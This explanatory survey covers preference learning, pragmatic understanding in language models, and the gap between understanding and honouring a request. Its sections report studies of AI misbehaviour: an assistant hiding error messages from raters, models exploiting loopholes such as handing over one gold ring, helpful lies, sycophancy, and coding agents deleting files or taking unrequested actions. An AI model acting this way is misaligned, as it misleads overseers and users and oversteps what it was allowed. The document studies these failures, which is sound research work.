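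The evidence about real people comes from a game in which a delivery vehicle crosses a grid of roads. Regret predicted players' preferences better than total reward did, and the reward functions learned with it led to better driving. But using regret requires people to recognise a good decision. A chess beginner might approve of a move that captures a free pawn because she doesn't see that it loses her queen.

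### The quiet log

Raters also make mistakes because they can't see everything. Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from a rater who sees only the log. They assume that the rater follows the softmax rule, but judges each log by the average reward she expects given what she believes happened.

Suppose a rater assigns a value of 0 to leaving a program out, −3 to a failed installation with visible errors, and −5 to one with hidden errors. When a log doesn't mention the program, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried to install the program. She therefore values that log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1 and prefers it to a log with visible errors 88% of the time. The reward model learns that hiding errors is 2 points better than showing them, when to her it is 2 points worse.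 Her feedback would discourage hiding errors only if she thought the chance of a hidden failure was more than 60%.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the assistant looks better to the rater by making her overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, the assistant does a worse job in order to make her underestimate it less. For instance, a sceptical rater might assume that a log with little output means the assistant did nothing, so the assistant learns to print long reports of its successes, which she would rather not read.

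Their main theorem assumes that what happens fully determines what the rater sees. Under this assumption, a policy that is best according to her feedback but not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy that her feedback doesn't rank top. An engineer can therefore use the theorem to decide which failures to look for, but not to predict how bad they will be.

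### Stuck on the ladder

Even if a rater sees everything, her choices can produce an inaccurate reward model when she values some things only as means to others. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, an assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes it and chose them to be healthy, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

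They show how much harm this confusion can do in a world with three states, which can be pictured as a robot waiting for plums to ripen, climbing a ladder and picking them. Waiting is worth 0, each moment on the ladder is worth −1, and picking the plums is worth a large number M. At each step of waiting, the robot has a small chance ε of being able to climb. Once on the ladder, it can pick the plums at the next step or stay where it is. After picking, it goes back to waiting.

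Say M is 1,000 and ε is 1%. The *value* of a state is how much reward the robot can expect from then on if it acts as well as possible, measured here relative to waiting. Suppose the reward model learns a mixture of 95% reward and 5% value:

| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On the ladder | −1 | 979 | 48 |
| Picking plums | 1,000 | 990 | about 1,000 |

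With the learned rewards, the robot stays on the ladder for ever, even though picking plums still has by far the highest reward. Staying there earns a learned reward of 48 per step, while a robot that keeps picking plums averages only about 10 because it spends most of its time waiting. By Alice's standards, staying on the ladder earns −1 per step, the worst possible average, when the robot could have earned nearly 10.

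Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this three-state world. Their theorem assumes that:

- apart from a change of scale or an added constant, the learned reward equals (1 − w) × reward + w × value
- w never falls below some fixed amount above zero, however small, as M and ε change
- the robot maximises its average learned reward over the long run.

Then if M is large enough and ε is small enough, the robot always ends up with the worst possible average of −1. In the plum example, a w of 2% would be enough.

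They also show how standard training could produce such a mixture. Suppose people judge each clip by its reward so far plus the value of the state it ends in, but the algorithm assumes they judge only by the reward so far. If the algorithm gets unlimited comparisons of single steps from the same starting point, and these comparisons together link all the states, it learns the value and treats it as the reward (w = 1). With longer clips, it learns some mixture of value and reward.

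The theorem covers only this small world, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of a mixture is probably too strict for real cases. They expect trouble more generally when the real goal is hard to revisit but a promising intermediate state is easy to stay in. Similarly, in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must cross a ladder to get a key, an agent trained on a learned reward function stayed on the top rung indefinitely. A chatbot that writes one reply and stops has less opportunity to do this than an agent that works towards a goal for days.

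The harm from this confusion depends on what people are judging. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers people who judge by regret while the algorithm treats their judgements as being about reward. Marklund and colleagues explain that the best policies then stay the same if the algorithm learns people's judgements exactly. When it learned them only approximately, agents did badly in several test tasks.

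### What would change in training

Interpreting feedback pragmatically means considering what the person was judging, what she had seen and what else she could have done. Engineers would keep the clicks but replace the formula that links them to rewards. They could use regret instead of total reward, or calculate what the rater probably believed when she saw a log that showed no errors.

Some evidence suggests that this helps. Virtual dogs that treated praise as a message learned the whole task, and the regret formula led to better driving in the delivery game. Lang and colleagues also tried modelling the rater's view, using a simulated rater whose beliefs the algorithm knew exactly. In four test cases, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the adjusted version found it in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because several reward functions still fitted the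 feedback. In the fourth case, the assistant still hid errors.

These tasks were all small and artificial, so they are weak evidence about how much a large language model would gain. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the main RLHF method for fine-tuning language models can be derived from either total reward or regret. Engineers who switched to regret could therefore end up running the same training procedure and only interpreting the scores differently.

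A more elaborate human model can also do harm, as Milli and Dragan found with demonstrations. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which, even when the rater's feedback is interpreted correctly, some reward functions that fit it lead to worse behaviour than ignoring her limited view. Real raters' beliefs are also unknown and differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues prove that a small error in the algorithm's guess about these beliefs causes only a small error in its conclusions, but only for cases where the feedback would settle the answer if the guess were correct.

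Changing the feedback may be easier than changing the formula. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the question is presented in the interface. A developer could therefore tell raters which to judge. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many low-effort ratings based on a partial view with a few high-effort ones based on everything that happened, and letting raters question the system about what they can't see. A rater who could ask whether the installation had failed wouldn't have to guess from a log with no error messages, although she would need a way to know that the answer was true.

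## How well language models grasp what people mean

Many people now tell AI systems what they want by typing to a language model, so what the model can learn about them depends on how well it follows ordinary conversation. Suppose a woman has asked her assistant to arrange a meeting and then remarks, "Priya can't make Thursday." Handling this well takes at least four abilities:

- *Choosing the intended reading.* She wants the assistant to suggest another day, although she has only stated a fact about Priya.
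- *Cancelling that reading when the context changes.* If she adds "but she's happy to miss it", the meeting should stay on Thursday.
- *Producing apt remarks.* If the assistant writes to the other guests that "some of us can make Friday", they will conclude that others can't.
- *Tracking what the speaker knows.* If Priya has since written that Thursday is fine after all, the woman may not have seen the message, and the assistant should mention it before moving anything.

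A multiple-choice test measures mainly the first of these. It might quote her remark and offer "She wants another day" as one of four possible meanings. The author of the test has then already thought of the right interpretation, and the format hints that the remark has a hidden meaning. A model that always preferred the non-literal option could score well, but it would also move the meeting when Priya was happy to miss it. (A model can also understand a request perfectly and evade it, which is a separate problem.)

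### The early tests

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) tested seven pragmatic phenomena. The largest models were accurate, and when they made mistakes they tended to choose the literal meaning over the other wrong answers, as people do. They had more trouble when the point of a remark depended on someone breaking a social expectation.

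*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022) tested whether models could tell if an indirect reply meant yes or no. For example, "It rained all day" means no in reply to "Did you water the plants?" Most kinds of model did significantly worse than people.

The gap on these tests has since become small. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ordinary version of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, gets 82.7% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 86.2% for people. On the questions from Hu and colleagues, it gets 81.7% and people get 86.4%. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes models as well below human performance, but it bases this on *PUB* (2024), a benchmark that tested much older models.

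### "If" and "only if"

"If the client phones, send her the draft" suggests that the assistant shouldn't send it otherwise. But if someone says "If the client phones, the draft is in the shared folder", the draft is presumably there whether or not she phones. Linguists call the second kind of sentence a *biscuit conditional*, after a philosopher's example about biscuits on a sideboard. The two sentences have the same form, so a listener has to work out from the content which reading makes sense.

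Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 313 people and 25 models on both kinds of conditional in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In the critical items, the "if" part was false. For example, Mary said Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, but he hasn't mowed it. The question is whether he got the money, and the expected answer is no. With the biscuit kind, the expected answer is yes, because the pizza is in the oven whether or not John is hungry.

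| | Expected answer, ordinary "if" | Expected answer, biscuit "if" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 3% |
| Falcon 7B | 6% | 47% |

Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, followed the logical truth table, in which a false "if" part leaves open whether the "then" part is true. Eight others, including Llama 3.3, read nearly every "if" as "only if". They scored well on ordinary conditionals as a result, so a test with only that kind would have overstated their understanding. Falcon tended to answer yes whatever the question. Neither openness, architecture nor special training for reasoning predicted which models did well.

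The scoring may have been too harsh on the models that answered literally. Someone asked whether Paul received the money could fairly reply that Mary's sentence doesn't settle it, but that answer got no credit. The items also look like logic exercises, so a model might reasonably treat them that way. Even people chose the biscuit reading only a little more than half the time, perhaps because "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven" is an odd thing to say about someone who isn't in the conversation. Applying the "only if" rule to both kinds of sentence is harder to defend, because "if" doesn't logically mean "only if", and the pizza is in the oven whether or not John is hungry.

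Morosi and colleagues ran these tests in October and November 2025. Most of the other models in this section also date from 2025 or are small, so their failures are weak evidence about the largest models of late 2026.

### "Well, that went… great"

A junior employee who tells her manager that she is happy to work through the weekend may not be happy. *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 300 short scenes like this, covering sarcasm, mixed signals, strategic politeness, passive aggression and changes of subject. Each scene specifies who is speaking to whom and which of them has more power. Three students labelled the speaker's main emotion in each scene, choosing from a list of eight, and seven models did the same. The best model matched the final label 25% of the time.

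The labels are unreliable, so the best model's 25% may not be as bad as it sounds. Chun and colleagues compare it with a human figure of 54%, but that is the share of scenes in which exactly two of the three students agreed, not how often people are right. In another 31% of scenes, all three chose different emotions. Individual students matched the final label 61% of the time on average, but their own votes had helped to decide it. Always answering "surprise" would have scored 23%, almost as much as the best model.

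Formatting problems also lowered some models' scores a lot. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked for an answer without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, the scoring program couldn't read its replies in 37% of scenes and counted them as wrong. Excluding those replies would raise its score from 13% to about 21%.

The most informative result is that the models did worst on sarcasm, averaging 15%, even though the students agreed with each other more about sarcasm than about anything else. Noisy labels can't easily explain that. But the task was to name an emotion, and a model can get the emotion wrong while understanding part of the situation. When a colleague wiped out a programmer's work for the day, a model that mistook the programmer's disappointment for anger might still know that things had gone badly.

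### Pia and Lisa

*When Contextual Inference Fails* tested cancellation more directly, by checking whether models adjust to two different speakers. A player builds structures from coloured blocks. If she has just built a green stack three blocks high and is then told to build "a yellow stack", she will naturally make it three high as well. One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, leaves out a number or colour only when the natural guess is right. The other, Literal Lisa, leaves them out just as often, but the natural guess is wrong for 8 of her 12 vague instructions. After each turn the player sees what the speaker wanted.

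A good listener would learn to stop guessing what Lisa leaves out of her instructions while still trusting what she says outright. In the first experiment, models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. When instructions were vague, GPT-5.1's confidence was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, compared with 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. People's confidence dropped more than any model's. When instructions were complete, the models stayed equally confident with both speakers, so to some extent they distinguished what a speaker said from what they had to guess.

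The models behaved less sensibly. Claude kept filling in the details Lisa left out regardless, and Gemini's trust never fully recovered after Pia took over from Lisa. Few people carried their mistrust over like this. An assistant that behaved as Claude did in this test would keep misreading a user who carelessly omits details, while one that behaved like Gemini might second-guess every user who came after her.

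### Recognising an apt remark and making one

If someone asks how old the present king of France is, a good reply points out that France has no king. A model may recognise such a reply as good and still answer "He is 54" when asked the question. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) compared how 14 models judged and produced responses on the same items, across three tasks.

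With false assumptions like this one, Mistral-7B corrected the speaker only 2% of the time in one set of questions but correctly judged over 30% of replies. In another task, models had to choose between words such as "the" and "a" (we say "the sun" because there is only one) or judge whether a sentence used the right one. Qwen-3-14B was 56 percentage points better at judging than at choosing. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time but scored 14 and 18 points lower as judges.

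The third task was about whether a conclusion follows from some statements, which is closer to logic than to conversation. Several small models were much better at judging a conclusion than at completing one. Luck could explain part of this, since a guess is right half the time on a true-or-false verdict and usually less often on a missing word. But luck can't explain the "the" and "a" result, where both roles had two options.

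Most models in that task were no more likely to choose the right word for an item when they had judged the same item correctly. A high score as a judge is therefore poor evidence that a model will write tactful, accurate messages. For GPT-5, inferring its skill as a judge from its choice of words would also have slightly overestimated that skill. This matters because developers often use one language model to grade another's replies, or have a model check its own replies before sending them.

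### Moore's paradox

In 1942, the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that asserting something implies you believe it. If a pupil reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it, her remark isn't odd, because she hasn't asserted that the gate is closed. To see the difference, a listener has to consider what the speaker believes and whether she is asserting the sentence or just reading it aloud.

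*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 models: Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. Overall, the models found Moore's sentences less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference. When the speaker was reading aloud, acceptance of Moore's sentences rose by 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and by 40 points without it. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points respectively, so the models were responding to more than the classroom setting.

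Zheng and colleagues then asked whether these good judgments came from reasoning about the speaker, as in the Rational Speech Act model. They described 12 situations to each model and asked what a woman called Robin would probably say in each. Separately, they told the model what Robin had said and asked which situations she could be in. If the model interprets Robin by working out what she would say in each situation, the two sets of answers should agree.

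Language models' predictions of what a speaker would say often conflicted with their explanations of what she had said. In one situation, Robin has seen evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Most models predicted that she would call it unsafe and wouldn't say "It's safe, but I don't believe that." Yet when told that she had said this, the same models considered her situation a likely explanation. With step-by-step reasoning, each family of models accepted as explanations between 27% and 58% of the situations in which it predicted Robin wouldn't say the sentence. There were fewer such mismatches without reasoning.

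The models may instead have recognised a famous puzzle. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning, although such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer. People might fail this consistency test too, given how rarely listeners in the study by Sikos and colleagues used speakers' careful choices. Remembering a rule also works well for sentences that philosophers have discussed for eighty years. It would help less when a colleague says something odd that nobody has written about, and the assistant has to work out whether she is joking, quoting someone or mistaken.

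### What training changes

*Instruction tuning* is further training on instructions paired with good responses. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* found that it helped models understand indirect replies when each training example had its own instruction, but that models tuned with one instruction per dataset still lagged well behind people. In *PUB*, instruction tuning helped small models much more than large ones, which did about as well without it.

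Having models think longer before answering doesn't reliably help. It increased the mismatches about Robin, and *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that it makes reasoning models read "some" and "or" literally. The kind of thinking seems to matter more. Park and colleagues train models to reason in ordinary words as the Rational Speech Act listener does, by asking what else the speaker could have said. If the woman had wanted to keep the meeting on Thursday, she would probably have said "Go ahead without Priya", so "Priya can't make Thursday" suggests that she wants to move it.

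Their method, PragReST, needs no human labels and no stronger model to learn from:

1. The model writes short scenes, each with a question about what someone meant and an answer. It then grades them and keeps the better half, which was 3,000 out of 6,000 for Qwen3-14B.
2. It answers the questions with the help of a script that tells it to compare the speaker's words with the alternatives. It keeps the responses it judges correct.
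3. It trains on those responses with the script removed, so that it learns to make the comparison unprompted.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for answers that it judges correct.

To find out whether the alternatives mattered, Park and colleagues also ran the whole procedure with a script that just asked for reasoning about the meaning in context. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Test | Ordinary model | Trained without alternatives | PragReST | People |
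|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from Hu and colleagues | 81.7% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Indirect yes-or-no replies | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| Figures of speech such as "Table six wants the bill" | 71.8% | 76.2% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The average gain is 5.5 percentage points. About 3 of those points come from the self-training in general and 2.5 from considering alternatives. Qwen3-8B gained 5.4 points, and two models from other families gained similar amounts. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

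It is surprising that a model can improve by grading itself, especially since its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on only 80 of the 100 examples they checked. The script presumably elicits an ability the model already had but seldom used. On the questions from Hu and colleagues, training roughly halved the errors in which the model took a remark literally or missed its purpose, but it didn't reduce the errors in which the model drew a conclusion that the scene didn't support.

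That last result matters for an assistant because a careless speaker's choice of words may mean nothing. These tests give each remark one right interpretation and include no careless speaker like Lisa, so a model could match the human score and still read far too much into what she leaves out.

### When to ask

An assistant that isn't sure what someone means can often ask. Suppose a woman says, "Send this to Sam," and she has two Sams in her contacts. The assistant is 90% sure she means her colleague. Sending the file to the right Sam is worth 2 to her, and having to answer a question is worth −1, so asking is worth 2 − 1 = 1. If the file is a lunch menu and sending it to the wrong Sam is worth −1, guessing is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7, so the assistant should send it to the colleague without asking. If the file contains salaries and a mistake is worth −30, guessing is worth 0.9 × 2 −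 0.1 × 30 = −1.2, so the assistant should ask.

*CAPTURE* (2026) states the general rule. Let *e* be the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, ε the chance that the user's answer misleads it, and κ the cost of asking as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. Then it should ask when:

e > κ + ε

In the second block-building experiment in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, players could ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. The gap between a correct and a wrong structure was therefore 20 points, and κ, the question penalty divided by that gap, was 0.25. The answers were always right, so ε, the rate of wrong answers, was 0, and a player should have asked whenever her guess was less than 75% likely to be right. If one answer in ten had been wrong, she should have asked only when her guess was less than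 65% likely to be right.

The natural guess is always right for Pia and right a third of the time for Lisa, so a player who asks only Lisa does best. For the 24 vague instructions, the expected scores are:

| Policy | Pia | Lisa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 120 | −40 | 80 |
| Always ask | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Ask only Lisa | 120 | 60 | 180 |

None of the three models came close to the third policy. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions and built 73% of the structures correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about nearly every vague instruction from either speaker and got 86% right. Claude Opus 4.5 got 89% right, asking Pia 8.5 questions on average and Lisa 9.5. In a version where questions carried no penalty but nobody answered them, half the people never asked a question. The other half at least adjusted in the right direction, asking on 37% of Lisa's turns and 28% of Pia's.

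In other tests, models more often ask too few questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises one study in which ten language models did so increasingly as conversations went on, and another in which agents tended to make up missing details when using software tools. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a typical case in which a user asks for an operating loss figure from a table that covers 2018 and 2019, and the model answers without asking which year she means.

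*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes part of the problem to training, which mostly teaches models to answer questions. When models do ask questions, they tend to ask safe, generic ones. "Could you tell me more about what you need?" takes as much of the woman's attention as "Sam Okafor or Sam Reed?" and may not reveal which Sam she means.

Tests of whether a model asks for clarification can be misleading if they contain only unclear requests, because a model that always asks will get full marks. *AgentAbstain* avoids this by pairing each task in which the agent should hold back with a similar one in which it should act. Sometimes the agent should search for the missing information before it either asks or acts. For example, the assistant could check which Sam the woman sent last month's salaries to. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes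 policies that search first, and compares policies by their total expected cost.

The rule also needs a realistic value for *e*. An assistant that expects people to be more rational than they are, as some language models do, will be too sure that it knows what they meant. The coding agents that acted on vague instructions show that a model may also hardly consider how much damage it could do, in which case it would treat the salaries much like the lunch menu.

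## Understanding a request and honouring it

Language models now follow ordinary conversation well enough to make this argument tempting:

1. A capable AI system can work out what we mean.
2. So it will do what we want.

We can't conclude that a system will do what we want just because it understands what we want. We also have to assume that it aims at what we want. A con man may understand his victims better than their friends do, and he uses that understanding to rob them. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, make the same point that people who have worked out what someone wants from them still have to decide whether to do it.

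A person who exploits a *loophole* understands what the speaker meant but deliberately acts on another meaning that the words allow. Someone who honestly misunderstood might do the same thing, which is why loopholes appeal to people who don't want to obey but are afraid to refuse.

### Toys on the bed

In one example from Bridgers and colleagues, a mother finds toys scattered around her daughter's room and says she doesn't want to see anything on the floor when she comes back. She returns to find the toys in a heap on the bed.

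Bridgers and colleagues asked 260 American parents about 425 children. The parents reported that 60% of the children exploited loopholes or used to, typically every few days to every few weeks. On average, this began at age five or six, peaked at seven or eight and tapered off at nine or ten. When one parent said "You need to do some reading", the child read a single sentence. Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’* describes a child who had to hold hands when crossing the road and held their own hands. Parents can misremember, or mistake confusion for cunning. Some reported loopholes at age two, but Bridgers and colleagues think these were probably honest misunderstandings.

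To find out why children do this, the researchers gave 55 adults stories in which a child obeys a parent, refuses or finds a loophole. On a scale from 0 (no trouble) to 3 (a lot of trouble), the adults rated the trouble they expected about 0.65 points lower for a loophole than for refusal. They also thought the parent would find a loophole funnier than obedience or refusal. In a pilot study, 20 children also expected less trouble for loopholes than for refusal. One explained, "It is doing what her mom said but not exactly what her mom meant." *Learning Loopholes*, a project with 733 participants, found that children also expect others to use loopholes more when goals conflict. According to Scientific American, the four-year-olds in that project expected a loophole to bring as much trouble as refusal.

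Some made-up numbers show why a loophole can be worthwhile. Suppose that keeping her toys out is worth 3 to the girl:

| What she does | Value of keeping the toys out | Trouble | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the toys away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| Heaps them on the bed | 3 | −2 | 1 |

She understands her mother equally well in every row. If doing what her mother wanted were worth 2 to her in itself, she would put the toys away. The tempting argument leaves out that value. The numbers may also change with age. When she is ten, her mother will find it harder to believe that she misunderstood. If the heap then brings trouble worth −4, its total falls to −1 and she may as well tidy up. Bridgers and colleagues suggest this as one reason why children use loopholes less as they get older.

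They also sketch a formal model in which the listener first interprets the request as in the Rational Speech Act model, then plans how to fulfil it. If the plan looks bad for her, she reconsiders the other possible interpretations and gives more weight to the useful ones.

People don't always expect a loophole to bring less trouble than refusal. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) asked 360 adults to rate, from 0 to 10, how much trouble adults in various stories would get into. In one harmless story, a man's housemate tells him not to bounce balls in the kitchen, so he bounces his basketball in the living room. In such stories, people expected a loophole to bring 1.1 points less trouble than refusal. In another story, a man steals a package from a neighbour's porch, and when his friend tells him to put it back, he does, but takes a different one. When the behaviour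 was morally wrong like this, the difference shrank to 0.25 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

### One gold ring

Bridgers and colleagues wrote in 2021 that machines of the time did not misunderstand people on purpose, just as a collapsing bridge is not being lazy. This seems right about the Roomba that drove backwards, since it had no representation of what its owner meant. The claim is less obvious for a language model that can state what the user meant and then do something else.

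Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested whether models exploit loopholes in requests. In one scenario, they prompted a model to keep as many of its gold rings as possible while still complying with the user, who then asked for "some" rings. Giving none would be a refusal, while giving only one would exploit a loophole, because someone who asks for some rings almost certainly wants more than one.

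In scenarios like this, Llama-3.1-70B gave exactly one item in 318 of 480 trials. When the researchers asked it separately whether the user wanted one item or more than one, it answered correctly every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen models generally gave more than one item, although they were no better than Llama at interpreting the request.

Llama and Gemini gave only one item even when they had 10,000, and the price of the items made no difference. A person trying to stay out of trouble would presumably give away more paper clips than sports cars.

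In another test, models played a card game with an ambiguous scoring rule. A card earned 10 points if it was diamond-shaped and had a white background or had a letter H, and 90 points otherwise. A black, heart-shaped card with an H earns 10 points if the rule means "(diamond-shaped and white) or H", but 90 if it means "diamond-shaped and (white or H)". The researchers also ran each case with the points swapped, so a model that always read the rule the same way would gain nothing overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been fairly generous with the rings, switched readings to its own advantage more than the other commercial models, though far less than it could have.

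The conflict in these tests came from the prompt, which told Llama to keep the rings. Llama arguably served whoever wrote the prompt at the user's expense. Its behaviour shows that understanding a user doesn't guarantee serving her, but it isn't evidence that Llama had goals of its own. The researchers tested its understanding with a separate question, so it may not have used that understanding when choosing a number. In one sample of its reasoning, Llama did note that "some" was ambiguous and pick the smallest possible quantity, though written reasoning can be misleading.

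These models are now old. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) reports a newer test of 12 models, in which following instructions conflicts with maximising a payoff. Its compliance index is 1 for a model that follows every instruction regardless of the payoff, and 0 for one that maximises the payoff regardless of the instructions. Seven models scored close to 1, while about two were fully non-compliant. Models of similar size and capability behaved differently, so compliance seems to depend on how developers design a model as well as on what it can do.

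The compliant models weren't clearly the best, since their obedience also made them exploitable. Only about two of the 12 accepted correction without being exploitable. The missing premise must therefore be that the system aims at what the user wants, not just that it obeys, and the user may want several things that conflict.

### Honesty against helpfulness

If someone asks the time, it is usually helpful to round it to the nearest five minutes, but not if she is setting her watch. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, treat these two aims as versions of Grice's maxims of Quality and Relation. They combine them in one formula:

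U = λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty

Honesty is 1 if a remark is true and −1 if it is false. Helpfulness is how well the listener's choices turn out after they hear the remark. λ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the speaker cares about helpfulness.

In the mushroom patch from earlier, the true remark "Spots are worth +1" led to a pick worth 0.77 on average, and the exaggeration "Spots are worth +2" led to one worth 0.99. The true remark therefore has a utility of 0.77λ + (1 − λ), and the exaggeration has a utility of 0.99λ − (1 − λ). A guide should exaggerate only if her λ is above 0.9. A guide with a λ of 0 would be as willing to say that green is worth +2, which is true but no help in that patch, as to make the true remark about spots. All these guides understand the tourist's situation equally well.

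Liu and colleagues had seven language models play the guide. They could test two of them before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made both more truthful and more helpful. Step-by-step reasoning made models more helpful, but it also led most of them to say more false things, many of which were helpful. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were always truthful and still generally helpful, so these lies were unnecessary. All seven models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

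### A one-star cake

Kindness can conflict with honesty too. Suppose a man asks a baker what she thought of his cake, which she would give one star out of five. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, use an extension of the Rational Speech Act model in which a polite speaker weighs three things:

- *Informational utility* is higher if the listener will infer her true opinion.
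- *Social utility* is higher if he will come away thinking she liked the cake.
- *Presentational utility* is higher if he will see her as having the balance of honesty and kindness that she wants to project. The number φ describes this balance, from 0 (only kind) to 1 (only informative).

To see how the weights matter, leave out the third part and suppose the baker can say one of three things. If she says "terrible", he will be 80% sure that she would give the cake one star, and his average guess will be 1.2 stars. If she says "not amazing", these figures are 40% and 2.2 stars, and if she says "amazing", they are 2% and 4.8 stars. Informational utility is the logarithm of the first figure, and social utility is the second:

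| Weights | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" | "Amazing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 informational, 0.2 social | 0.06 | −0.29 | −2.17 |
| 0.5 each | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 informational, 0.8 social | 0.92 | 1.58 | 3.06 |

With equal weights, her best choice is to say "not amazing". People asked to be both informative and kind also tend to choose indirect phrases like this to describe bad work.

Murthy and colleagues gave language models similar stories and used inverse planning to infer which weights best explained the models' answers. By default, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI leaned towards trying to appear informative, and did so more strongly when they reasoned before answering. Telling them to pursue a particular goal, such as making someone feel good, changed their behaviour much more than it changed people's.

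With that goal, the models had a low φ and a high presentational weight, but low weights on information and the listener's feelings. A speaker with these weights mostly wants to seem kind. Murthy and colleagues had proposed this combination as a sign of *sycophancy*, the tendency to please a user at the expense of the truth. They also tracked small open models through training on human preferences. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data.

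The models could only choose among eight phrases, and the three goals came from research on people. A language model might choose its words for quite different reasons that fit the same weights on those goals. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about inferring people's wants from their behaviour applies to machines too.

### Different norms for different conversations

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Grice's maxims are a good starting point for AI systems, but that what they require depends on the purpose of the conversation. A scientific paper should be precise and support its claims with evidence. A school textbook can simplify, and scientists chatting about what to study next can share untested hunches. Public political debate is meant to let people who disagree cooperate as equals, so civility matters more there.

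Scientific talk also involves value judgements. If scientists demand a lot of evidence before calling a chemical toxic, they raise fewer false alarms, which helps producers, but they also miss more dangerous chemicals, which harms consumers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think an AI system should be able to explain such judgements when necessary.

The right standard for judging a remark also depends on what kind of remark it is. "It's raining" is a good answer if it is true. "Seek therapy" is good advice if it serves an end the listener has reason to pursue. A promise is good only if the speaker keeps it, so a system that won't remember the conversation shouldn't promise to check in next week.

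This approach fits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal that AI systems follow norms suited to their social role. However, people don't usually say which kind of conversation they are having. Someone who asks whether a pesticide is safe may be doing homework, deciding what to spray on her roses or starting a political argument. The assistant has to infer which norms apply, and it can get this wrong even when it is trying to follow the right ones.

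### Doing more than the user asked

An assistant can also fail by reading too much into a request. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a casual request to clean up a folder of five files. A cautious agent deletes the obvious rubbish and asks about the rest. An overeager one also deletes an old settings file that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Users rarely list everything that is off limits, so the agent has to work out the limits from context.

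*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews results from this benchmark, which has 500 harmless tasks. When the researchers removed an explicit statement of what the agent was authorised to do, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0% to 17.1%. The review suggests that the agent was reacting to the wording of that statement instead of inferring the limits from the task. This may be true, but a new employee would probably also overstep more often if nobody told her the limits. Whatever the explanation, 17.1% is a high rate for an agent that can delete files.

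The agent that deletes the passwords may have misunderstood the request, or it may have recognised that the user would object and given this too little weight. A better model of what people mean would help only in the first case. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by asking the agent separately whether the user would want the file deleted, as Choi and colleagues did with the rings.

Agents can also overreach outside programming. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervise an agent through a scripted day of errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions go beyond the day's goals, such as phoning the airport without being asked or reading the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget.

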